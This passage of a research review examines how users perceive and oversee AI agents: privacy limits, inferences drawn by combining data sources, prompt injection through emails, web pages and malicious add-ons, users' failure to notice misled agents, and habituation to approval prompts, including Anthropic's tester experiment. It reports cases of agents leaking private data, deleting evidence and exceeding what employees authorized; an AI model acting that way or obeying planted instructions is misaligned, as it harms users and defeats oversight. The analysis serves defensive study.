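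People can nevertheless become less restrictive when an agent gets good results. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' test of PrivWeb said they trusted an agent more when it completed more of the task, and another said they would allow access to sensitive information if the task required it. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people were more willing to delegate a task if they had already used AI for it or expected to save money. The survey can't establish whether the use or the willingness came first, because people who are comfortable delegating may use AI more.

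### Whether stated limits hold

Researchers call the gap between people's stated privacy concerns and their behavior the "privacy paradox". For example, in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, participants often advised others to read privacy policies and adjust their settings, but rarely did so themselves.

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) argues against reading this as indifference, because nobody can make a sound decision without knowing how a company will use the data or what harm could follow. The UK survey fits this argument, since most respondents didn't know about training or how to avoid it. Some people may also be resigned. One PrivWeb tester didn't worry much about the agent because the same information had probably leaked long ago.

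In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, privacy concern did not predict how much people wanted to automate a task once the analysis adjusted for trust and other factors. Privacy may matter little when people delegate, but if people who worry about it also trust the agent less, adjusting for trust would hide part of the effect of that worry. The survey also measured preferences about imagined tasks, so it can't show whether people stick to their limits when they use an agent.

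*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, is more informative because it used people's own data. The researchers asked 450 Americans for personal information, including facts they would not want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then spoke for each participant in a group chat with software playing either two colleagues or two relatives.

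A third of the participants (150 people) had an agent with access to everything they had provided, including the facts they wanted to keep private. Each of them saw at least one sensitive item in the agent's messages, and the system was designed to flag such items. Yet only 62.7% recognized that the agent had used information they had marked as sensitive.

People who had to approve every message were only slightly more likely to recognize the leak than those who could only watch (62% versus 58%). When the agent asked for approval only after detecting something sensitive, 68% recognized it. Each group had 50 people, so the gap between 62% and 68% is three people and could easily be chance. But 19 of the 50 people who had to approve every message failed to recognize a leak of something they had explicitly wanted to keep private, which is a poor result for human approval as a safeguard.

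The participants did care about their limits. Those whose agents never received the sensitive facts reported less privacy concern, more trust and more willingness to use the agent. Withholding the facts also worked better than checking the agent's messages for them, since an agent can't reveal something it never had. However, no real colleague or relative read the messages, and people might check more carefully if a real person were going to read them.

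### Harmless pieces that become harmful together

A sensitivity ranking helps prevent direct disclosure. An agent can't pass on a passport number that the user never gave it and that isn't in any file or account it can open. But each item is ranked separately, and some facts become sensitive only when an agent combines them.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to prepare a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a lunch at the same time. The contact list identifies the lunch companion as a recruiter for a competitor. The search history includes a query about whether non-compete clauses, which restrict employees from joining a rival, are valid. The agent infers that the user may be looking for another job and says so in the report, which goes to the user's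 manager.

Nobody attacked the agent or planted any instructions. The user might have hesitated over the bank statement, but because of the account number rather than a lunch. A calendar and a contact list look harmless, and many people would connect both to an agent without much thought.

Qiao and colleagues wrote 1,000 artificial cases in which an agent could infer something private only by combining two to five sources. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are no longer the newest. On average, the models completed 98% of the tasks and disclosed the private conclusion in 88.6% of cases. Telling the models to protect privacy helped only slightly. The researchers built every case so that a leak was possible, so the 88.6% figure doesn't measure how often leaks happen in ordinary use.

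In the expense example, the user could have withheld the search history and still received a report. Withholding a source wouldn't have worked in the test cases, because every source that contributed to the private conclusion also held something the task required. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes how the pieces of a private fact can even be spread across several agents, none of which reveals it alone.

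Permissions can combine in the same way. Suppose someone refuses to type a card number into an agent but lets it read their email, open web pages and send replies. Each permission seems ordinary for an assistant, but together they supply all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A ranking of private data is especially likely to miss the risk from web pages, because they contain nothing that belongs to the user.

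## Whether users see documents, web pages and add-ons as a danger

People who don't know that an agent may treat text on a web page as instructions will give little thought to which pages, files and add-ons they let it read. They will also have less reason to be suspicious when the agent later proposes something strange.

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks the general public whether material an agent only reads can change what it does. A researcher could run one at little cost by describing an agent that summarizes a stranger's email and asking people to write down what might go wrong. The question would have to be open-ended, because an answer option such as "the email could give the agent orders" would suggest the danger to respondents. For now, the evidence about the public is indirect. It comes from studies of what people worry about, which add-ons they pick and whether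 they notice that an agent has gone wrong, and most participants in these studies are more technical than the average user.

### Worries and habits

The 15 agent users whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed for PrivWeb saw risks in websites, but often because they thought the site would collect their data. One thought that searching on Ctrip, a Chinese travel site, gave the company a perfect opportunity to gather personal information. Others feared that an agent would take more data than it needed, make things up or operate a page clumsily. None of these worries implies a suspicion that the site's text might direct the agent, though some users may have suspected this and not thought to mention it.

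Many of the British chatbot users whom Grosse and Ebert surveyed shared content they hadn't created. Doing the same with an agent would give it text written by strangers, but we can't tell from this habit whether people consider such text harmless or have never thought about it.

Habits from ordinary browsing may also mislead people. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 39 people and six agents the same web tasks, such as booking travel, on pages the researchers had made hostile. When a privacy policy with malicious terms popped up, 97.4% of the people consented. Attacks of this kind succeeded against several agents 66% to 74% of the time, though those agents used models that are now old.

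People can skip a privacy policy because, in their experience, nothing happens when they do, but an agent may read the whole text and act on it. Chen and colleagues conclude that simple human oversight may not reliably prevent such failures. However, the people in these tasks were acting for themselves, so their consent is weak evidence of how they would supervise an agent or what they believe about one.

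A user who suspects a page and inspects its code may still find nothing. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a site's operator could show instructions only to AI agents and give everyone else a harmless version of the page. Users would then have to be cautious because they already know that pages can steer agents.

### What OpenClaw users discuss

Some users know that content an agent reads can be dangerous. One warned on Reddit that a malicious email, web page or document could make OpenClaw leak data or run commands. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) quoted that user in the title of their paper, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*. They collected more than 25,000 posts from January to July 2026 on 13 Reddit forums related to OpenClaw. Two language models searched the posts for security concerns, and human reviewers read the 1,218 that both models had picked.

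Only 162 posts, fewer than seven in a thousand, described a concrete security concern. The true number could be higher, because the researchers checked only 200 of the posts that both models had rejected. They found no mistakes, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of 1.5%. At that rate, the models would have wrongly rejected about 360 of some 24,000 posts, more than twice as many as the study kept.

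Akhond and colleagues then listed the weaknesses that each post described. They added 180 security reports from OpenClaw's page on GitHub, where developers track bugs, for a total of 521 weaknesses.

| Concern | Share of weaknesses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 35.3% | An agent sends messages without permission |
| Exposure | 18.4% | Private chats leak through a badly configured installation |
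| Injection | 16.7% | A malicious email influences the agent |
| Execution | 11.7% | A skill steals login keys |
| Secrets | 6.7% | OpenClaw stores passwords in plain text |
| Network | 4.2% | Outsiders can reach the agent over the internet |
| Resources | 3.5% | An agent gets stuck in a loop overnight and runs up costs |
| Monitoring | 3.5% | No record exists of what the agent did |

These are shares of weaknesses, not of users, and 192 of the 521 came from GitHub. The injection category also includes ordinary programming errors in how software handles input. The table therefore doesn't show how many OpenClaw users worry about planted instructions.

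The small number of security posts also does not show that everyone else is unaware of the danger. People often post because they want something to work, and they have little reason to mention a danger they take for granted. The count depends heavily on how a concern is defined. Ma and colleagues looked for concerns about access in general and found them in about a tenth of their accounts.

The advice that users gave each other also centered on access. Of the 543 suggestions that Akhond and colleagues extracted from the comments, 27% were about limiting what the agent could reach, 17% were about isolating it, for example on a separate virtual machine, and 12% were about being careful with add-ons. Keeping a human in control, such as by having the agent ask before it changes anything, made up 10%. Limiting access reduces the damage a misled agent can do, so it is good advice even for people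 who haven't heard of injection.

### Telling harmful add-ons from safe ones

*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could recognize a harmful add-on before installing it. The researchers recruited 20 people, mostly developers, researchers and students in software engineering or AI. Six had a security role, 18 already knew something about MCP, and only two had no technical experience. The researchers built a mock online marketplace listing 13 MCP servers, four of them harmful.

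Participants first picked servers for a travel-planning agent, with no hint of any danger. They chose about three each, and 15 of the 20 participants (75%) picked at least one harmful server. That is close to chance, since picking three of the 13 servers at random would include a harmful one 71% of the time. One participant explained that they focused on what the servers could do.

Song and colleagues then told the 20 participants that four of the servers were harmful and asked which ones. One person found all four and eight people found none. Together, the participants found 23 of a possible 80, and they would have found about 25 if each had picked four servers at random. The comparison is rough because the study doesn't report how many servers people named or how many safe ones they wrongly named as harmful. Security experience seemed to help. The six people with a security role found 13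 of a possible 24, compared with 10 of 56 for everyone else, although one of the six found none.

The way participants searched is better evidence of what they believed. Fourteen relied mainly on the source code, checking how a program handled files and what it contacted. These are sensible ways to find a malicious program, but the agent also reads a server's written description of its tools, and that text can mislead it. Song and colleagues report that even participants with security or development experience had limited awareness of this danger. The same oversight would be expected from people who hold folk models of viruses as bad programs, but here people who write software made it too.

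Three participants had a language model inspect the code, and it found suspicious functions in two of the harmful servers. One of the three said the model missed another because it misclassified the malicious text as an ordinary tool description. When Song and colleagues revealed the four harmful servers, no participant could explain how all four worked.

Checking the code still makes sense, because that is often where the problems are. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025 and flagged 26.1% for at least one vulnerability. Vulnerabilities included careless practices, such as asking for excessive permissions, as well as deliberate attacks, and 5.2% of the skills had patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent. The odds of a vulnerability were about twice as high for skills with scripts as for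 skills with only instructions.

Liu and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what users approve and what a skill does. For example, a user may approve a skill for converting images and not realize that it can then read files and download code without further approval.

The participants in *Beyond the Protocol* did poorly at checking for themselves, and 16 of the 20 thought that the marketplaces should act as security gatekeepers. At least 14 said that star ratings, verified badges and a professional appearance made them more trusting.

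That trust is premature. Song and colleagues submitted a test server to three real marketplaces. It contained a harmless stand-in for malicious code, and its documentation described it as a simulated attack. All three marketplaces accepted it, and one labeled it "safe to use".

Passing an automated scan doesn't show that an add-on is safe either. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, cite a study by Koc and colleagues that ran three scanners on 67,453 skills submitted to OpenClaw's add-on store. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, more than 80% were flagged by only one. The scanners look for different things, such as malware in the files or risky instructions, so each may miss dangers that another would catch.

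### An experiment with misled agents

Choosing an add-on is a single decision that people can take their time over. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied whether people working with an agent notice when it has been misled. They built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform with simulated inboxes, résumés and other working materials. The 303 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. About 87% used AI every day or frequently, 89% had a university degree, and 39% worked in IT or another technical job.

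Each person did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The introduction encouraged participants to focus on the work and didn't reveal that the study was about security. In every task, an attack misled the agent through its inputs, its memory or its tools.

| Misled through | The agent's job | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Write cover letters | A letter contained an odd spelling |
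| Inputs | Choose the best job applicant | It overrated one applicant |
| Inputs | Report on a depression questionnaire | It overstated the patient's risk |
| Inputs | Assess an applicant's code | It gave a flawed assessment |
| Inputs | Answer a question from web sources | It made up citations |
| Memory | Suggest a software package | It recommended a malicious one |
| Memory | Book an appointment and a flight | It put private health details in the flight booking |
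| Memory | Review and answer email | It sent out private information and deleted the evidence |
| Tools | Compare transport options | It overstated one company's price |

Participants also saw one of three warnings. The static notice appeared once, at the start. The persistent reminder was a small icon and message shown with each of the agent's answers. The interactive alert appeared when the agent produced something suspicious, and the user had to acknowledge it before continuing.

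Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in what the agent produced for each task. The rate of noticing was 8.6% with the static notice (183 people), 20.0% with the persistent reminder (60 people) and 25.0% with the interactive alert (60 people). Participants with the static notice correctly identified the attack only 2.7% of the time. The equivalent figure for the alert appears to be 17.2%, but the paper is inconsistent about what that number measures.

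Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but the figures only fit if they are shares of tasks. The 183 people did 549 tasks, and 47 of those make 8.6%. The other two rates correspond to 36 and 45 out of 180 tasks. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something in at least one of three attacks. That is better than the 8.6% suggests, but the other 218 noticed nothing.

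Some attacks were much easier to spot than others. Anyone who read the cover letter closely could see the odd spelling, but the email agent deleted the evidence, and a traveler can't recognize an inflated price without knowing the right one. With the alert instead of the static notice, the share of people who noticed the attack rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for the web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% for transport and from 9.3% to 15% for email.

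Li and colleagues explain that an interruption helps most when the user can easily check what is wrong. This is plausible, but only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is three people. The email result is still worrying because an agent handling email is likely to read text from strangers and have access to private information it could send back.

### What the detection rates measure

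HAT-Lab measures whether people notice signs of an attack, not whether they believe a web page can steer an agent. Someone who knows that it can may still overlook a made-up citation, and someone who spots an odd spelling may attribute it to a bug. The very low identification rate suggests that few participants thought of an attack, but some could have recognized one in general terms without being able to describe how it worked.

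The noticing rate may also overstate how many people noticed, because Li and colleagues counted "unsure" as well as "yes" and don't report the two answers separately. Some of the 47 positive answers may come from people who had only a vague doubt about an unfamiliar tool.

An experiment can check for false alarms by giving some participants an agent that nobody has attacked and counting how often they still report something odd. The paper describes no such control, so the false alarm rate is unknown. If people would call 5% of normal outputs questionable, more than half of the 8.6% could be false alarms. The alert may also have made people more suspicious in general without making them better at telling an attack from normal work. If the 17.2% is an identification rate, some participants did learn what was wrong, though the alert may have pointed them toward the answer.

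The questionnaire may also have inflated the reported rates. After asking about the cover letters, it revealed that one of them contained manipulated content and asked how severe such a problem would be. It isn't clear whether participants read this before answering the questions about their other tasks. If they did, they had good reason to start looking for problems, or to remember some in hindsight.

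This also weakens Li and colleagues' claim of an "awareness-action gap", in which people know when a task is risky but don't act any more safely. Participants rated the attack on the depression questionnaire as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. If the severity question followed the same pattern in every task, though, participants gave their ratings after learning of the attack, so the ratings can't show that they were aware of the risk while they worked.

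The group sizes in the comparison of the three warnings are inconsistent. Li and colleagues write in their method section that they randomly assigned participants to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but they report results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. They don't explain the change, and if the final groups weren't random, they may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

Taken at face value, the gap between the static notice and the alert is far too large to be chance. The gap between the reminder and the alert could be chance, since a difference of 36 against 45 tasks would come up about a quarter of the time even if the two worked equally well. One reason the static notice did poorly is that only 24% of the people who received it confirmed having seen it.

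### Expertise and confidence

Li and colleagues claim that people with advanced IT or coding skills are easier to deceive than others, which they call an "expert's paradox". With the static notice, experts noticed something in 6.8% of tasks and general users in 9.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of what an agent produces and assume the agent works properly.

The numbers don't establish this. They are 14 of 207 tasks for the experts and 33 of 342 for the others, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 24% of the time. The paper reports no test of this difference. Experts also did slightly worse with the other two warnings, but chance could still easily explain the difference when all three warnings are pooled (44 of 357 tasks for experts and 84 of 552 for the others). Since each person contributed three tasks, the real uncertainty is probably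 greater.

The two groups didn't do the same mix of tasks either, because the researchers gave the medical and coding tasks to people with relevant backgrounds. In the coding tasks, experts noticed something 0% and 9.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for general users. Those percentages would fit 22 experts and 37 general users, and if so, the difference is only a few people. Technical skill seems to have offered no visible protection. Security experience may help, judging by the six people who did comparatively well in *Beyond the Protocol*.

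Before the tasks, about three quarters of participants felt sure that they could identify problems with AI, but confidence didn't help. The more confident people noticed something about as often as the less confident (8.0% of tasks versus 8.9%). Those who noticed an attack and those who didn't had also started with almost equal confidence. By contrast, 19 of the 20 participants in *Beyond the Protocol* doubted their ability to identify harmful servers, but they said so after trying.

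The evidence is mixed on whether skeptical users are more likely to notice an attack. People who distrusted the agent's work during a task noticed something odd 23% of the time, compared with 7% for those who trusted it. But they reported their trust after the task, and people who have just seen something odd will naturally trust the agent less. Trust measured beforehand made no difference in one of the paper's analyses, but in another, people who noticed an attack had started out slightly less trusting.

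### Why people missed the attacks

Li and colleagues derive six patterns of thinking from participants' comments. In "task-focused tunneling", people concentrate so hard on finishing the job that they have no attention left for anything else. An IT professional gave this as the reason for missing the warnings. In "partial verification", people check the first few results and trust the rest if those are right. In "utility override", people recognize a security concern but put up with it because the agent is so useful.

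"Algorithmic adherence" is the assumption that an agent that performs well must also be safe. "Vigilance degradation" is a gradual loss of caution after good experiences. One teacher, for example, used to think AI needed double or triple checking but found that "this was just fine". In the last pattern, "transparency preference", people take a security warning as a sign that the system is trustworthy.

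The paper also describes an escalation in which people first find an agent useful, then check it less, and finally rely on its judgment instead of their own. This may well happen, but the evidence is remarks by different people after a single short session. Researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks to show it.

Some further evidence supports the "transparency preference". Participants who saw the persistent reminder or the interactive alert but didn't notice any attack often said their trust in AI had increased. One said the alert had made them more aware of threats and "improved my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, people who missed the attacks rated the experience more pleasant than those who noticed one (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5).

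Li and colleagues take the high ratings as a sign that users value an interruption that protects them, but the most satisfied users were the ones the warnings had failed to protect. Every participant also received some kind of warning, so the study can't separate the effect of the warnings from the satisfaction of completing three tasks with a capable assistant. People who noticed an attack became warier, and in the reminder and alert groups more than 90% of them said they would be more cautious in future.

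## Repeated prompts and the loss of attention

People pay less attention to something they have seen many times, whether or not they mean to. Most participants in the HAT-Lab experiment missed every attack in a session of about 40 minutes. Someone who uses an agent at work may answer its prompts every day for months, nearly all of which look alike and turn out to be harmless.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), the brain forms a model of a warning the first time a person sees it and compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the person looks less closely. This happens without conscious awareness. Vance and colleagues add that researchers have found habituation in every organism they have studied, even single-celled ones. It is normally useful, because an animal that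 reacted to every harmless noise would have little energy left for real threats.

A user may also stop reading prompts on purpose. Someone who has read 200 prompts and found them all harmless can reasonably conclude that the next one isn't worth five seconds. Herley made a similar argument about security advice. Such users know they have stopped reading, can explain why, and can start again when a task involves a bank account. A habituated user, by contrast, may intend to read every prompt and still not notice when one is different.

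Habit can have the same result. A habit is a learned action that a cue triggers automatically, such as pressing Enter whenever a dialog box appears. The term "approval fatigue" usually covers all of these, since it means only that people answer prompts less carefully as the number of prompts grows.

An experiment can distinguish habituation from a reasoned decision to stop reading prompts, which a record of clicks can't do. A new design or a day's rest should restore a habituated person's attention. Neither makes prompts more worth reading, so neither should change the behavior of someone who stopped reading on purpose. That person should start again if dangerous prompts become more common or mistakes more harmful. Removing harmless prompts should help in both cases.

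### Browser warnings and consent dialogs

Security researchers came to have a low opinion of warnings because most participants in laboratory studies in the 2000s clicked straight through them. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked this against real browsing. They counted 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013, using data from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage statistics. The table shows how often users clicked through to the site.

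| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity (an SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings of five of the six kinds. They also heeded warnings more often when the warnings were more likely to be right. Malware and phishing warnings were almost never false alarms, whereas many SSL warnings appeared because a site's owner had made a mistake, such as letting a security certificate expire.

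The large gap between the browsers' click-through rates for SSL warnings comes partly from which warnings were counted. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, a person who turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites when their certificates failed, so its users had fewer chances to turn back from a warning that mattered. This could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. A high click-through rate can therefore depend as much on which warnings a product shows as on how carefully people respond to them.

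Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings for the most common SSL error, which made up 56% of the browser's SSL warnings. For expired certificates, which made up 18%, the rate was 57%. Users also decided faster on the common error, clicking through about half of the warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt attribute this to warning fatigue. But someone who opens the same badly configured office website every morning may also click through quickly because they already know how to respond. Akhawe and Felt had no data on which sites people visited, so they couldn't distinguish fatigue from experience with a particular site.

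Some users were thinking about what they did. In 21% of the cases where Firefox users opened the dialog for accepting a site, they unticked the box that would have made the exception permanent.

These results are encouraging, but the warnings were rare. Chrome installations that showed any SSL warnings averaged fewer than four in about five weeks, while a coding agent can ask for approval that many times in a few minutes.

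Dialogs that people see constantly have a worse record. In Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010), 80,000 users of an online privacy tool received one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. The study used response times and visits to the help page as signs of whether someone had thought about the answer. The more the dialog looked like a software license agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made people less likely to consent, the opposite of what research in social psychology would have predicted. Böhme and Köpsell conclude that years of license agreements, which people must accept to use a program, had trained them to accept anything similar.

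That is closer to habit than to habituation in the strict sense, because people had learned that "accept" gets them to the program. They can then treat a new dialog the way they treat an old one, so an approval prompt that resembles a cookie banner may get little attention even the first time it appears.

*The Fog of Warnings* describes the same kind of carry-over for attention. Its three experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging, show that people who have become used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings that look like them. This can happen even when people know which is which. A user's attention to an agent's prompts may therefore depend partly on how many other pop-ups they have dismissed that day.

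### Brain scans and a three-week field test

Habituation can start very early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They found that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further exposures.

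Vance and colleagues extended this kind of experiment to a working week. Fifteen people aged 19 to 29 spent half an hour a day in a scanner for five days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 40 security warnings that appeared four times apiece. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others were "polymorphic", meaning their appearance changed, for example by gaining a red background or jiggling.

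Participants' eyes came to rest on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. The changing warnings held attention better.

Participants had to rate the severity of each image, and they did so 99.8% of the time, even as they looked at the warnings less and less. Users who answer all their approval prompts may likewise be taking in very little of the content.

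Looking less at a familiar warning isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person can recognize it at a glance. Participants in the scanner experiment also had nothing at stake. To find out whether behavior changes too, Vance and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment in which 102 students used their own Android phones.

Each weekday, the students had to install and rank three unfamiliar apps from an online app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students never to install an app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. Every student passed a quiz on these rules. The students saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day, more than a third of which listed a forbidden permission.

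Students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. The rate fell to 55% among the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same, compared with 76% among the 47 whose warnings kept changing.

The 21-point gap at the end is good evidence that attention was part of the problem, because only the appearance of the warnings differed between the groups. Students may have reasonably decided that the store was harmless after they installed forbidden apps and nobody charged their credit cards, but both groups would have learned this equally well. The 11-point fall among students with changing warnings might be habituation that the new designs didn't prevent, a reasoned loss of caution, or boredom with the study.

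This took only 75 warnings, five a day for 15 days. A busy user of a coding agent could see that many in a morning. The danger was also common, and students could recognize it easily by looking for four phrases they had memorized. In most approval prompts, danger is neither common nor easy to recognize.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic has directly tested people's attention to approval prompts. In August 2026 it announced that auto mode, an automated reviewer, would become the default for many users of Claude Code, its coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment comparing this reviewer with people.

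A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one ordinary approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

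The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that the reviewer had allowed. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
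| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom rows help show whether a person can catch what a machine misses. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the reviewer also blocked, but only 5% of the ones it allowed. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the testers and the reviewer seem to have struggled with some of the same commands. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than requiring the reviewer's approval alone.

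Testers also became less likely to block dangerous commands as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

This decline looks like habituation, but it could have other causes. The testers may have been tired, or they may have concluded from 50 harmless prompts that the rest would be harmless too. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when each tester would see it. If those who got through 50 prompts were mostly fast workers who clicked without reading, part of the decline would reflect differences between people rather than a change in anyone's attention.

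Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts in the session, so repetition within a session can explain only a small part of the failure. Some may have arrived habituated by their everyday work. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that habituation persists across a working week. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

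Anthropic sells Claude Code and had an interest in showing that its reviewer outperforms people. It doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a different set of 10,000, taken from employees' real work.

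The earlier post also includes a harder test than the experiment with paid testers. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorized. Anthropic wrote that someone who carefully checks every action might be worse off switching to the reviewer. The August experiment suggests that few people check that carefully, at least in a test.

The test setting probably made people seem less careful than they are. A wrong approval did the testers no harm, since the command never ran and the projects weren't theirs. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 laboratory study of 57 people in which 53% clicked through a security warning on a bank's website, compared with 36% of the participants who used their own passwords. In a later study, 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the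 task.

On the other hand, Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, and people working alone at home don't have that to keep them alert. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a careful attacker's prompt or an agent's accidental error would be harder to spot. The catch rate for real users could be well above 13.6% or below it. But it would have to be about six times as high to match the automated reviewer, and the consequences of a mistake would have to change people's behavior enormously to close that gap.

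### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. In March 2026 it had put the figure at 93%. Neither figure alone shows that people are careless.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who blocks every dangerous action and nothing else will approve 99.9% of prompts. People who approve 97% deny 30 prompts in 1,000, which is too many by that standard, because at most one of those denials can stop a dangerous action. In the other cases, users presumably wanted the agent to do something else or were being cautious.

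The approval rate depends on the share of prompts that are dangerous (d), the share of dangerous prompts that the user blocks (the catch rate, c) and the share of harmless prompts that the user denies anyway (f):

approval rate = 1 − [d × c + (1 − d) × f]

When dangerous prompts are rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how people treat harmless requests. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and two users each deny 2.9% of harmless prompts. The first user catches every dangerous command and approves 97.0% of all prompts. The second catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and approves 97.1% of all prompts. Their approval rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the second user provides little protection.

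For the same reason, the rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret. People may have become less careful, but the agent may also have become better at proposing actions they want. The mix of prompts may have changed too, as users switch prompts off or set rules that approve some actions in advance. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. People are evidently willing to say no to an agent. But rejecting a plan usually means disagreeing about how to do the work, which is a different skill from recognizing a dangerous command.

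Only an experiment that plants a known danger, or an audit of what people approved, can measure the catch rate. Despite its limits, the 1,053-person study is therefore much more useful than the approval rate.

### A year of prompts

A low catch rate matters more as the number of dangerous prompts a person sees increases. Anthropic says developers face "dozens or hundreds" of permission decisions a day. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of reports of agents damaging files, describes users who switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

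A developer who answers 50 prompts on each of 250 working days answers 12,500 a year. The table shows how many dangerous actions this developer would be expected to approve in that time, based on the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how common dangerous actions are, so the table uses three guesses.

| Share of prompts that are dangerous | Dangerous prompts a year | Missed at 17% (early in a session) | Missed at 13.6% (all testers) | Missed at 5% (after 50 prompts) | Missed at 89% (automated reviewer) |
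|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

These numbers hold only if the catch rates carry over from the test to real work and stay the same all year. Every dangerous action also counts equally in them, although many would do little damage, such as deleting a folder that has a backup.

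If one in 10,000 prompts is dangerous, a developer with the testers' average catch rate has about a two in three chance of approving at least one dangerous action during the year. With the automated reviewer, the chance that at least one gets through is about 13%. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, the chances are about 10% for the developer and 1% with the automated reviewer.

The figures in the three columns for human reviewers are surprisingly close. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who stayed as alert as the testers were early in a session would catch 2.1 of the year's 12 or 13 dangerous actions instead of 0.6, but would still miss about ten. To make approval a strong safeguard, an agent's designers would have to raise the catch rate at the start of a session as well as prevent its decline.

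Answering 12,500 prompts at five seconds each also takes about 17 hours. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the developer stops 1.7 dangerous actions in that time, or about one every ten hours. That time may be well spent if one of those actions would have erased a company's customer records. If only one prompt in 10,000 is for a dangerous action, each catch takes about 100 hours, and Herley's argument for ignoring the prompts starts to look strong.

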